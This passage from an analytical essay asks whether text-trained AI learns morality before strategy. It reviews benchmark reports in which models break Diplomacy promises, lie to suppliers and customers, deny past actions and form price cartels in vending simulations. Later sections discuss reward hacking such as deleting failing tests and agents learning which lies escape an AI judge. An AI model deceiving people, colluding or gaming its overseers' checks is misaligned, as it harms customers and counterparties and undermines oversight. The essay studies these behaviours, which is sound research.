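To check the judging, the researchers had GPT-4o judge 50 messages at three randomness settings, and the judgements agreed 84% of the time. Because the same model made them all, this agreement measures the model's consistency and is weak evidence of whether its judgements were right.

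A broken promise of neutrality or defence is better evidence of betrayal, because breaking one usually takes an action. Kimi-K2 broke about half of its defensive promises and Gemini-2.5-Flash about a fifth. Kimi-K2 also promised more joint attacks, but this explains little of the gap between the two models' overall rates of broken promises. With the same mix of promises as Gemini-2.5-Flash, it would still have broken about 48%.

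### Lies and changes of plan

A broken promise is a lie only if the model did not mean it. After each negotiation in Duffy and colleagues' study, a model wrote a private summary of the moves it had agreed to and whether it intended to fulfil them. Researchers could compare these summaries with the model's promises and orders to help judge whether it had lied. If a model promised support, wrote privately that it would not give it, and then did not, the promise was probably insincere. The betrayal rates use only the messages and orders, so they count broken commitments whether or not the model was lying.

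One game shows why the notes are useful. In autumn 1906, Kimi-K2, playing France, demanded that Italy withdraw two armies. In return, it offered to send one of its armies to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarised zone. Italy complied fully. In spring 1908, France used the army in Tuscany to attack Rome. In the diary entry that Duffy and colleagues quote, Kimi-K2 wrote that the army was "positioned to threaten Italy" and that the move would disrupt Italy's southern holdings. It gave only military reasons and did not mention the agreement.

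Kimi-K2 learned from a vast amount of human writing, so it surely has some representation of what it means to break a promise. But that concept played no visible part in the decision in that entry, where the model compared positions and gains around Rome much as Cicero's planner would have.

The prompt may have contributed to this. It gave each model the goal of "world domination", advised it to expand aggressively, and left open whether agreements would be kept, though it did not tell the models to lie. The betrayals are therefore evidence that the models will deceive in a game that permits it, with some encouragement from the prompt. They do not show that the models would break promises elsewhere.

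Other prompt experiments show that wording can strongly affect play. When Duffy and colleagues told Devstral-Small that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards", along with other aggressive advice, it won 9 of 10 games as France, up from 3 of 10. The researchers measured orders, captured centres and wins, so it is unclear whether the same wording also led to more broken promises.

Claude refused to betray its allies despite this encouragement to expand. One measurement in *Democratizing Diplomacy* supports Every's description of this behaviour. As they gained supply centres, nearly all the models rated their relations with the other powers much lower, but Claude 4 Opus did not. This suggests that Claude was generally disposed to cooperate and did not merely miss opportunities to attack, but it does not show whether the model used a concept of honesty or had a strong habit of being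 agreeable.

### Werewolf and poker

In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and the rest are villagers. The players discuss who the werewolves might be and vote to eliminate suspects. Werewolves have to deceive the others, because answering every question truthfully would expose them.

Google DeepMind and the data-science website Kaggle run Game Arena, a public site where AI models compete. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) announced that the site was adding Werewolf and poker to its original game, chess. Two Google models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, held the top two places in Werewolf on 22 January. Kelly reports that the models noticed when players' claims didn't match their votes, and used this to persuade their teammates. Kelly also describes the game as a way to test how well a model can deceive, without real consequences.

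A single ranking mixes the skill of lying with the skill of catching liars. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* therefore rates each model separately as a werewolf and as a villager. Each pair of the seven models played 10 matches, for a total of 210. In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues also measured lying and lie detection separately, and they report that language models can deceive convincingly but remain weak at detecting deception in others.

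In games such as Werewolf, language models are worse at detecting lies than at telling them, even though they were trained on many stories about liars and how people caught them. The difference may come from how much each player knows. A liar knows which of its statements are false, while a villager has to work this out from a few minutes of talk. Human Diplomacy players were also poor at recognising which messages were lies.

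Lying in Werewolf is purely a move in the game. The rules assign it to some players, and everyone knows this. A model's high rating as a werewolf is not evidence of whether it would mislead its users.

Strategy and honesty are even easier to tell apart in poker. Game Arena uses two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the game that Libratus won in 2017, and its launch tournament matched the top eight models on the poker leaderboard. A bet is not a statement, and the opponents have agreed to face bluffs, so a model that refused to bluff on principle would give up chips for no moral gain. Poker results therefore show how well a model judges risk, but they are poor evidence of its honesty.

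### A simulated year in business

Business simulations are less clearly games, since a customer who asks for a refund has not agreed to be bluffed. *Vending-Bench 2*, from the research institute Epoch AI, describes a test built by the company Andon Labs in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom are adversarial. Its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. The model was instructed to do whatever it took to maximize that balance.

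In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 turned a starting balance of $500 into about $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro. *Inc.* quotes Andon Labs as saying that the model was "highly motivated to win" and took concerning actions more often than earlier models. It lied to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds. It once offered a customer $3.50, then decided against it after further reasoning.

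Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several models operate machines at the same location. The news site Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 formed a cartel there that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this several simulated months later. It also sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals that badly needed stock.

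A change of plan can explain many of Cicero's broken promises, but not Opus 4.6's denial, which was a false statement about something it had already done. The only innocent explanation is that the model had lost track of the event, which is possible in a run that long. The invented price quotations that Andon Labs found in later tests are harder to excuse, because a model negotiating with one supplier can check its own records for a rival offer.

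### Which models misbehaved, and whether it paid

Andon Labs tested a series of Claude models in 2026, and the models' conduct did not improve steadily. According to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Of these behaviors, Opus 4.8 showed only price-fixing, and less often. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that deceptive negotiation had returned. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that it had "a competing distributor quoting lower". It also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent customer whose prices it could control. Against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it was the only model to start price collusion.

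Opus 4.8 also earned less than its predecessors, perhaps because it was more honest, because it lost more information about earlier events in the run, or both. Andon Labs identified the loss of information as a possible cause. On its highest setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, which forced the software to condense the model's record of the run more than twice as often.

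A comparison between two other models suggests the opposite. In the Arena, GPT-5.5 made more money than Opus 4.7, though it quoted real prices to suppliers and refunded every customer who asked. Opus 4.7 invented quotations and paid no refunds. GPT-5.5's main fault was joining price cartels. The result shows that a model could win without lying to customers or suppliers, but not that honesty is more profitable, since the models differ in many other respects. Because the same benchmark produced such different behaviour, the prompt alone cannot explain how the models acted.

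### Truces and price floors

In a later round of the Arena, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 played against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 also invented quotations from competing suppliers and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs.

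At one point Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. It later proposed similar arrangements anyway, in which the competitors would divide up the products or agree on minimum prices. The model had the legal concept and applied it correctly to a new case without being told to, but profit still determined what it did.

GPT-5.6 Sol broke fewer truces, including one it had proposed. In a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), all three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15. As soon as the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

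The models face the same incentive as players in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose customers buy 90 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest machine. If all three models charge $2.15, each sells 30 bottles and makes a profit of $19.50. If Sol alone charges $2.14, it sells all 90 and makes $57.60, while the others make nothing until they respond. A program trained only to maximize its own profit would find the same move. A language model can also invent the agreement, describe its benefits to the others in persuasive English, and then exploit their trust.

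Broken truces are an awkward measure of moral conduct, however. A truce between sellers is often an agreement to overcharge customers, who gain when somebody breaks it. A model that refused to join any cartel would break no truces, and neither would one that joined a cartel and kept prices high. The counts also depend on how many truces each model made. Invented quotations and unpaid refunds are better evidence, because in both cases the model misled or shortchanged somebody who had done nothing to it.

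All of these results come from a simulation in which Andon Labs prompted the models to make a profit by almost any means. They are evidence that some models will lie under such a prompt, even to parties who have not consented to a game. To find out whether the same models would lie without it, Andon Labs would need to run them with an instruction such as "run an honest business", or with no instruction beyond the task.

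### Training a language model to win

The models in these tests had no extra training for the games. Developers can also train a language model on a game, as Lewis and colleagues did in 2017, when their bargaining program began to feign interest in items that were worthless to it. If training a modern model to win makes it less honest, a moral concept it learned from text might not last long once training rewards strategy.

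In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), Zhang, Zhai and colleagues trained several small language models on games in which some players hide their allegiance, such as Werewolf, Avalon and Secret Hitler. In the initial experiments, the model controlled one player and received a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost. A model assigned a hidden adversary's role could therefore earn reward by misleading the others.

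Rewarding the model only for winning worked poorly. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 during training but ended at about 0.38. In Avalon, it rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 but was unstable. A game's result depends on many statements and votes by several players, so the final reward is weak evidence of which of the model's own statements helped.

The researchers had more success when they rewarded particular skills. Training one model with about 7 billion parameters to identify each player's hidden team in Avalon raised its accuracy from 55% to 78%. Models also learned to influence other players' votes when they were rewarded directly for doing so. This reward depends on how the listeners vote, so a false argument receives the same reward as a true one if it changes the same votes. Human evaluators rated the trained models higher for strategic competence, persuasiveness and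 social usefulness. A persuasive liar could do well on all of these measures, because none of them tracks honesty.

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) looks more closely at how trained models talk. The researchers first trained models to imitate the turns of winning players, then used reinforcement learning. Imitation mostly taught the models restraint. In the game Chameleon, players who know a secret word have to show that they know it without revealing it to the one player who doesn't. The models named the word in 90% of their speeches before training and in 28% afterwards.

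Reinforcement learning then made the models more forceful. They called for a vote against a named player in 32% of speeches, up from 8%, and more often voted for players who were hiding something. They also cited specific evidence somewhat more often. Even so, the researchers conclude that the trained agents favour accusations that cannot be disproved from the game's record, such as "I'm leaning toward Anna", over factual claims that can, such as "Anna voted against the last mission".

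Vaguer speech makes dishonesty harder to detect because the other players have less to check. It is not the same as lying more, since a player who voices a vague suspicion may be sincere. Rewarding the models for winning seems to have encouraged statements that nobody can hold them to account for, without any reward for saying false things.

The same experiments offer some evidence that such habits carry over to new games. The models called for more votes against named players both in the games they had trained on and in new ones. Their ability to win carried over less well. When training continued past 180 steps, their win rate rose from 81.1% to 85.6% in the training games but fell from 54.4% to 44.7% in unfamiliar ones.

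All of those were still games about hidden roles. To find out whether training to win affects honesty elsewhere, researchers could train two copies of the same model, one only in roles that win by finding the truth and the other only in roles that win by hiding it. They could give both copies and the original model ordinary work, such as reporting on a task that had gone wrong, and compare how often each covered up a failure. If only the copy trained to hide the truth did so more often than the original, the deception would have carried over from the games. If both copies did, the cause would more likely be training to win in general.

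The Claude models in the vending tests are a looser comparison because Anthropic trained each somewhat differently. Deceptive negotiation largely disappeared in Opus 4.8 and returned within weeks in Fable 5, which suggests that how readily a model lies for profit depends on training details that can change between releases. Andon Labs tested only the finished models, so its results cannot show which details mattered.

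## Does the morality-first order depend on training on text?

Every model in Andon Labs' tests, honest or not, had learned from human writing before it ran a vending machine, and any of them could probably have explained what is wrong with promising a refund and not paying it. The game-playing programs of the 2010s learned from no such writing and show no sign of the idea. This suggests that the text made the difference, and that an AI built without it would develop in the strategy-first order that Bostrom and Yudkowsky expected. The argument has four steps:

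1. AlphaGo, the poker programs and similar systems gained strategic skill without gaining moral concepts.
2. They lacked moral concepts because of what they trained on, and not because each could do only one thing.
3. Language models gained their moral concepts from human text.
4. So a general system that learned mainly from reward and experience would become a good strategist before it had moral concepts.

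The claim about AlphaGo and the poker programs is fairly safe, because a concept of harm would not have helped them predict a winner or win chips, though nobody has searched their networks for moral concepts. The other steps are harder to defend. The conclusion matters in practice now because David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaStar, has raised more than a billion dollars to build a general AI that learns mainly by trial and error.

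### Text or breadth?

AlphaGo differs from a language model in two respects at once. It learned from no human writing, and it can do only one thing. Comparing the two systems therefore cannot show which difference explains why only one of them seems to have moral concepts. This table sorts the systems by both:

| | Narrow (one game or task) | General (many kinds of task) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned without human text | AlphaGo, AlphaZero, AlphaStar, Libratus, Pluribus, Cicero's planner | No clear example; DeepMind's XLand agents come closest |
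| Learned from human text | The 2017 bargaining program, Cicero's language model | GPT-4, Claude, Gemini |

Cicero appears twice because its language model learned from text, while its planner received conversations only as predictions of people's moves.

There are four simple explanations of where moral concepts come from, and each predicts which kinds of system would have them:

| What gives a system moral concepts | Narrow, no text | Narrow, text | General, no text | General, text |
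|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Breadth alone | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Either one | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only both together | No | No | No | Yes |

AlphaGo and GPT-4 fit every row. The conclusion about general systems requires a "No" in the column for general systems without text, and two of the rows have one. The argument can therefore work with a weaker claim than the one in its second step. Even if Go was too narrow for any program to learn about harm from it, a general system without text would still lack moral concepts as long as breadth alone is not enough to produce them.

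Lewis and colleagues' bargaining program is the best example of a narrow system that learned from text. It began messages with "Deal" and then made a counteroffer, which suggests that it had not learned what a commitment is. That counts slightly against the idea that training on any text is enough to produce the morality-first order, but the program's text was a few thousand conversations about books, hats and balls, which contain little about right and wrong. Cicero's language model is a poor test because it was trained on a wide range of text before its developers used it for a single game.

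General systems trained without text are rarer. In 2021 DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train agents in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world that generates a huge variety of games. The agents could then play some games they had never practised, including forms of hide and seek. Their skills were much broader than AlphaGo's, but all the games took place in the same sort of environment, with goals such as standing near a certain object. The agents had no property to steal and no way to make a promise, so we would learn little about the effects of breadth from finding that they had no concept of honesty. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns games without being given their rules, is not a better test, because DeepMind trained it separately on each game.

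Animals are a closer fit than any of these machines. Chimpanzees deal with food, danger and rivals without reading about them. In the draft *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022), the philosopher Travis LaCroix describes some animal behaviour as proto-moral and cites an argument that great apes take part in practices such as reciprocity, caring and solidarity. He acknowledges that the dispute over whether to call this morality may be partly about words. Humans also had moral ideas long before writing.

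These cases count against the claim that a general learner needs text to gain the beginnings of morality. But apes and people inherit social drives from ancestors who depended on one another, and human children have parents who talk to them. A machine whose reward was profit or victory would start without either advantage, so these cases leave open whether a machine could gain the beginnings of morality from experience with a reward its designer chose.

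### Whether skill at Go is the right kind of intelligence

The argument also assumes that a general system would be a broader version of AlphaGo. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, dispute this assumption. They distinguish instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal, from general intelligence, which people have and which includes the ability to reconsider goals. In their view, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, while the fear that a superintelligent machine would escape human control depends on general intelligence. An argument that combines the two claims therefore uses "intelligence" in two different senses.

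Müller and Cannon use the examples of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which are far better than any person at reaching a fixed goal but threaten nobody, because they have no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to reason about things outside the game, such as the fact that it cannot win if somebody turns it off. They argue that a machine able to do this should also be able to consider whether winning matters. An adult playing chess with a young child can see that the point is for both to enjoy it, and may let the child win or even stop playing to deal with something more important.

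To illustrate the difficulty, Müller and Cannon imagine "AlphaGo+++", a massively improved Go program. People who fear such machines readily suppose that it could think of robbing a bank to bribe its human opponent, but not that it could think keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason to draw the line there.

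If they are right, breadth might supply moral concepts without text. An agent that deals with people has to predict when they will feel cheated and how they will respond, and it cannot do this well without some representation of fairness. It would represent fairness as a fact about people, like their need for sleep. This would still count as a moral concept, since a system can have the concept without acting on it.

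In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replied that the machine could have all of these thoughts and still pursue its original goal. He separates two senses in which a thought may be "accessible". A thought is weakly accessible if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligent machine can consider anything that people can, including whether killing everybody has negative utility, but it will not accept every claim it considers. For example, greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false.

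Whether the moral claim is false depends on what "negative utility" means. If it means "fewer wins at Go", then killing everybody has zero utility as long as the number of wins stays the same. Häggström grants that the term might have a meaning independent of the machine's goal, such as the number of violations of the Ten Commandments, or suffering minus pleasure summed over all sentient beings. A Go-playing machine might accept either version as fact, but the fact would motivate it only if moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, which Kant and Hume disagreed about. Häggström leaves some issues about moral realism unsettled.

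Häggström also explains why reflection need not change a goal. Suppose a machine that maximises paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its standard is the number of paperclips, so keeping the old goal nearly always wins. He describes an exception in which a stronger machine threatens to destroy the paperclip maximiser unless it changes its goal, and offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximiser accepts because that yields more paperclips, so it changes its goal through the same kind of calculation that it uses for everything else.

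Häggström has the stronger argument about what a machine would have to do, because a machine could be able to consider a goal without having a standard by which to reject it. Müller and Cannon make a good point that AlphaGo is weak evidence about a machine that can think outside its game, because such a machine would have abilities that AlphaGo lacks.

Neither side addresses the order in which a machine learns. Both define superintelligence as surpassing people in nearly every field, including ethical reasoning, so the finished machine would have moral concepts. The strategy-first expectation is about the earlier period, when people could still correct the machine. A general agent trained without text would probably begin to represent fairness when it started dealing with people whose reactions affected its reward. Its planning skills would come first if it spent its early training in simulations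 without people, but planning and a concept of fairness might develop together if it trained among people from the start.

### What language contributes

LaCroix (2024) argues in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment. He does not claim that it is sufficient. People who speak the same language often fail to align their values.

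LaCroix's main argument compares AI with the principal-agent problem in economics, which can arise whenever one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent). A car owner wants a mechanic to do only the necessary repairs, while the mechanic may profit from unnecessary ones. An owner who knew everything the mechanic knew could write a contract that left no room for cheating. According to LaCroix, the conflict of interest causes trouble only because the mechanic has information that the owner lacks. The agent may have hidden knowledge, as when job applicants know their own abilities better than the employer does, or may take hidden actions, as when an insured person runs risks the insurer can't see. Even when both parties know the facts, a court may be unable to verify them.

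LaCroix adds that two parties can fail even when their interests are identical. If one player picks a number, another has to guess it, and both win a prize for a correct guess, the guesser will usually fail unless they can communicate. He concludes that aligning values is primarily a matter of transferring information, and that complicated values require a rich channel of communication. Natural language is uniquely suited to this because speakers can combine a limited stock of words into an unlimited number of new sentences.

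A second argument concerns the goals that designers give to machines. Early AI programs followed hand-written rules and failed in situations the rules did not cover. Modern systems learn how to act, but designers still fix the quantity that training optimises, and in LaCroix's view these goals are as brittle as the old rules. One way round this is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches somebody's behaviour and infers the reward that would explain it. But many different rewards explain the same behaviour. A person who eats an apple every morning may love apples, be following a doctor's orders, or have nothing else in the house, and an observer could find out which by asking.

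LaCroix's argument about information doesn't establish his stronger conclusion, because a contract controls an agent only if somebody can enforce it. In Kramár and colleagues' Diplomacy games, programs could see the contracts and the moves, but the Conditional Deviators still broke their contracts until other programs punished them. LaCroix notes that the economic result holds in a particular model and may not carry over to real life. His weaker claim, that language is highly valuable for aligning values, is more convincing.

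Even the strong form only partly supports the claim that text gave language models their moral concepts. LaCroix is writing about the ability to communicate, which a system might acquire without predicting billions of sentences. He is also writing about alignment, which requires more than having a concept. And he denies that present language models have the linguistic ability he means. He thinks they handle syntax impressively but that their output is literally meaningless until a human reader interprets it.

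That denial is hard to reconcile with how recent models behave. Claude Opus 5 recognized that price-fixing might be illegal, which is the kind of transfer to a new case that a concept makes possible. LaCroix himself says that his arguments do not require more than a functional understanding of language for solving certain forms of misalignment. His warning against confusing usefulness with alignment is better supported, since Opus 5 went on to propose similar arrangements.

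The Cosmos Institute gave the best reason for crediting text, which is that predicting how people praise and accuse one another requires some representation of how such arguments go. A direct test would be to remove moral language from the training text and see whether moral concepts still appeared. This would be difficult because people express approval and blame in everything from restaurant reviews to football reports, and a filter strict enough to catch it all might leave a much less capable model. The two models would then differ in breadth as well as text, which is also the flaw in comparing AlphaGo with GPT-4.

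A model trained on text learns about manipulation along with morality, because human writing includes swindles, propaganda and novels about deception. To predict a con artist's next line, a model needs some representation of what the victim believes and what would change the victim's mind. LaCroix cites evidence that children's language skills develop together with their understanding of other people's thoughts, and that language helps people reason about what others will do based on their beliefs. A liar needs these same abilities. Pluribus could bluff at poker without representing anybody's beliefs, but it could not have made up a price quote from a rival supplier.

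So the morality-first order holds only for some kinds of strategy. Language models could describe a fair division, and how to cheat someone out of one, before they could carry out a plan over a long task, such as running a simulated business for a year. If models learn moral concepts and the means of manipulation together, trainers can build on the concepts early, but models won't have learned about honesty before they learn how to deceive.

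### Learning from experience

Some prominent researchers want to reduce AI's dependence on human writing. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton predict that new agents will acquire superhuman abilities "by learning predominantly from experience". Sutton helped found modern reinforcement learning, and Silver was his doctoral student. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects the essay with Sutton's 2019 "bitter lesson" that methods relying on massive computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human insight.

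Silver has since founded a London-based company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the idea. It aims to build what he calls an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*. The project is modeled on AlphaZero's self-play. Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária* reports that Silver compared human data to a fossil fuel that offered a remarkable shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable fuel. Silver also said that a superintelligence should discover new forms of science, technology, government or economics on its own.

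Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of about $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever in Europe. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing (Adshead 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that six senior people had joined Silver. Three of them had worked with him on AlphaStar, including Junhyuk Oh, who will run reinforcement learning. Sutton founded a similar venture, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises Sutton's view that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

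Neither company has yet shown that a text-free general system is possible. AlphaZero had the exact rules of Go, could easily play millions of games, and received an unambiguous result at the end of each. Most real-world problems have none of these features. AlphaStar, which several of Ineffable's founders worked on, performed very poorly in tests where it had no human games to learn from. Sutton and Javed argue that the world is massively more complex than any simulator. They propose an agent that never stops learning, but it would still need to survive its early mistakes.

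Such a system might therefore never become a strategist, and then the order in which it learned things would not matter. If it did become one, Silver's ambition to have it discover forms of government would raise the moral problem directly, because whether one government is better than another depends on what the people living under it need and can tolerate. The system could learn this from human writing, from the people themselves, or from a reward designed to capture it.

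Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, thinks nobody knows how to design that reward. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will consist of reinforcement learning agents more like MuZero than like language models. But he strongly disagrees that making such agents obey people or care about them is a straightforward problem with a known solution.

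Byrnes bases his argument in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) on how designers express what they want. People can instruct a language model in ordinary words, and the model interprets them with concepts it learned from human writing. In reinforcement learning, the reward function is computer code. Suppose a household robot loses a point for every dirty plate its camera can see. It can raise its score by washing the plates, hiding them or covering the camera, and the code doesn't reward washing more than the other two. Byrnes expects failures of this sort to "come roaring back". Yudkowsky described such failures with the Outcome Pump, and language models had made them seem old-fashioned.

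Byrnes adds that even a well-chosen reward can teach the wrong goal, because an agent may learn to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward in training. He expects open-ended learning to make this worse, since the agent keeps changing after its designers have tested it. He thinks the usual remedy, watching for bad behaviour and adjusting the reward, will eventually fail catastrophically. It does seem ill-suited to an agent clever enough to behave well while its designers are watching.

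He accepts that a reward-trained mind could turn out well, and he gives people as an example. In his view, the parts of the human brain's reward system that matter here are not very complicated, yet people at least sometimes have good values. He thinks much of the complexity of human values comes from what people learn and think about during their lives, and that a brain-like AI could in principle do the same. On this account, good values come from a particular kind of reward rather than from text. A general system trained without text might or might not develop them, depending on whether its designers had found a reward that worked as the human one does.

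A commenter on Byrnes's post was more hopeful, suggesting that developers may be unable to make agents extremely capable without stopping them from cheating on their rewards, and that this work would also produce the tools for alignment. The commenter leaned towards this view on the evidence of OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, but admitted the evidence could easily change. The suggestion is plausible for cheating that makes a product useless. Developers have a strong reason to fix a coding agent that deletes failing tests, because it annoys paying customers. They have less reason to notice cheating that makes the product look better, such as an agent concealing a mistake well.

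The word "predominantly" in Silver and Sutton's prediction also allows for an agent that starts from human text and then learns far more from its own experience. Such an agent would have moral concepts before it had long-term strategic skill, as today's language models did. The strategy-first conclusion would not apply to it, but it might lose the benefit of having learned morality first.

### When the part that acts does not consult the part that knows

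Cicero shows that moral knowledge can have little effect on what a system does. Its language model had learned to talk about betrayal, but its planner gave promises little weight, so Cicero could make a sincere promise and then break it. Making the language model more honest would change what it said about the planned moves, and might make it promise more cautiously, but would not make the planner keep those promises.

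Müller and Cannon similarly ask whether a machine could have moral insight without moral motivation. Cicero does not settle the question, since it is doubtful that either half of the system had moral insight in their sense. But it illustrates one version of the separation, in which engineers put whatever represents betrayal in one component and whatever chooses actions in another, with only a narrow connection between them.

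A general-purpose language model has no such division, so whatever it has learned about honesty is at least available when it acts, though the model may not use it. Kimi-K2 and Claude 4 Opus both learned from text, yet in Diplomacy Kimi-K2 often broke its agreements and Claude 4 Opus reportedly refused to. The difference must come from something else, such as later training.

Reward training could move a language model towards Cicero's condition without separating it into parts. Suppose that in some situation a text-trained model tells the truth 95% of the time and lies the other 5%, and that lying earns 1 more point of reward. One common design subtracts a penalty for departing from the text-trained model, much as piKL penalised Cicero's planner for departing from human play. The probabilities that maximise reward minus this penalty follow piKL's formula, with the text-trained model in place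 of the model of human play and the reward in place of the expected score. If λ, the strength of the penalty, is 1, the model lies about 13% of the time. If λ is 0.2, it lies about 89% of the time. If the trainers catch the lie and it earns 1 point less than the truth, the rate with λ at 1 falls to about 2%.

Without any such penalty, the model's starting honesty only delays the change. If each round of training multiplies the odds of a lie by 1.1, a model that starts with odds of 19 to 1 in favour of the truth will be as likely to lie as not after 31 rounds. Starting odds of 999 to 1 are more than 50 times longer, but the model reaches the same point after only 73 rounds. The delay from a firm disposition learned from text is proportional to the logarithm of its starting odds, and the direction of the change depends entirely on the reward.

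Real training is more complicated than this calculation. It adjusts the whole network at once, so a model that learns to lie in one situation may start lying in others, or it may learn to lie only where lying is rewarded. Training also can't reward a lie that the model never tries. Developers reward honesty too, which makes lying less likely. The calculation is a reason to watch what gets rewarded, not a forecast that language models will become dishonest.

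The experiments that trained language models to win social games did not measure whether the models became less honest in ordinary work, which is the most important question. The conduct of successive Claude models in the vending tests was uneven, which is hard to reconcile with a steady decline caused by increasing reward training.

Designers can also use moral knowledge to train an agent without requiring the agent to consult it. If a language model can tell good outcomes from bad ones, as Barnett argued, it could rate the behavior of an agent that learned without text, and its ratings could become part of the agent's reward. This would partly address Byrnes's worry about rewards written in code, because the code could call a model that can distinguish washing the plates from hiding them.

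The agent would then be training against the judge. Suppose it gains 1 point for a successful lie and loses 4 when the judge catches it. If the judge catches a share c of the lies, the average reward per lie is (1 − c) − 4c = 1 − 5c, which is positive whenever the judge misses more than four in five. A larger penalty lowers the share that the judge has to catch, but the agent will also learn which lies escape, and those will make up more of the lies it tells. Byrnes expects approaches that rely on this kind of feedback to fail. The Werewolf results give him some support, since language models there were better at deceiving one another than at detecting deception.
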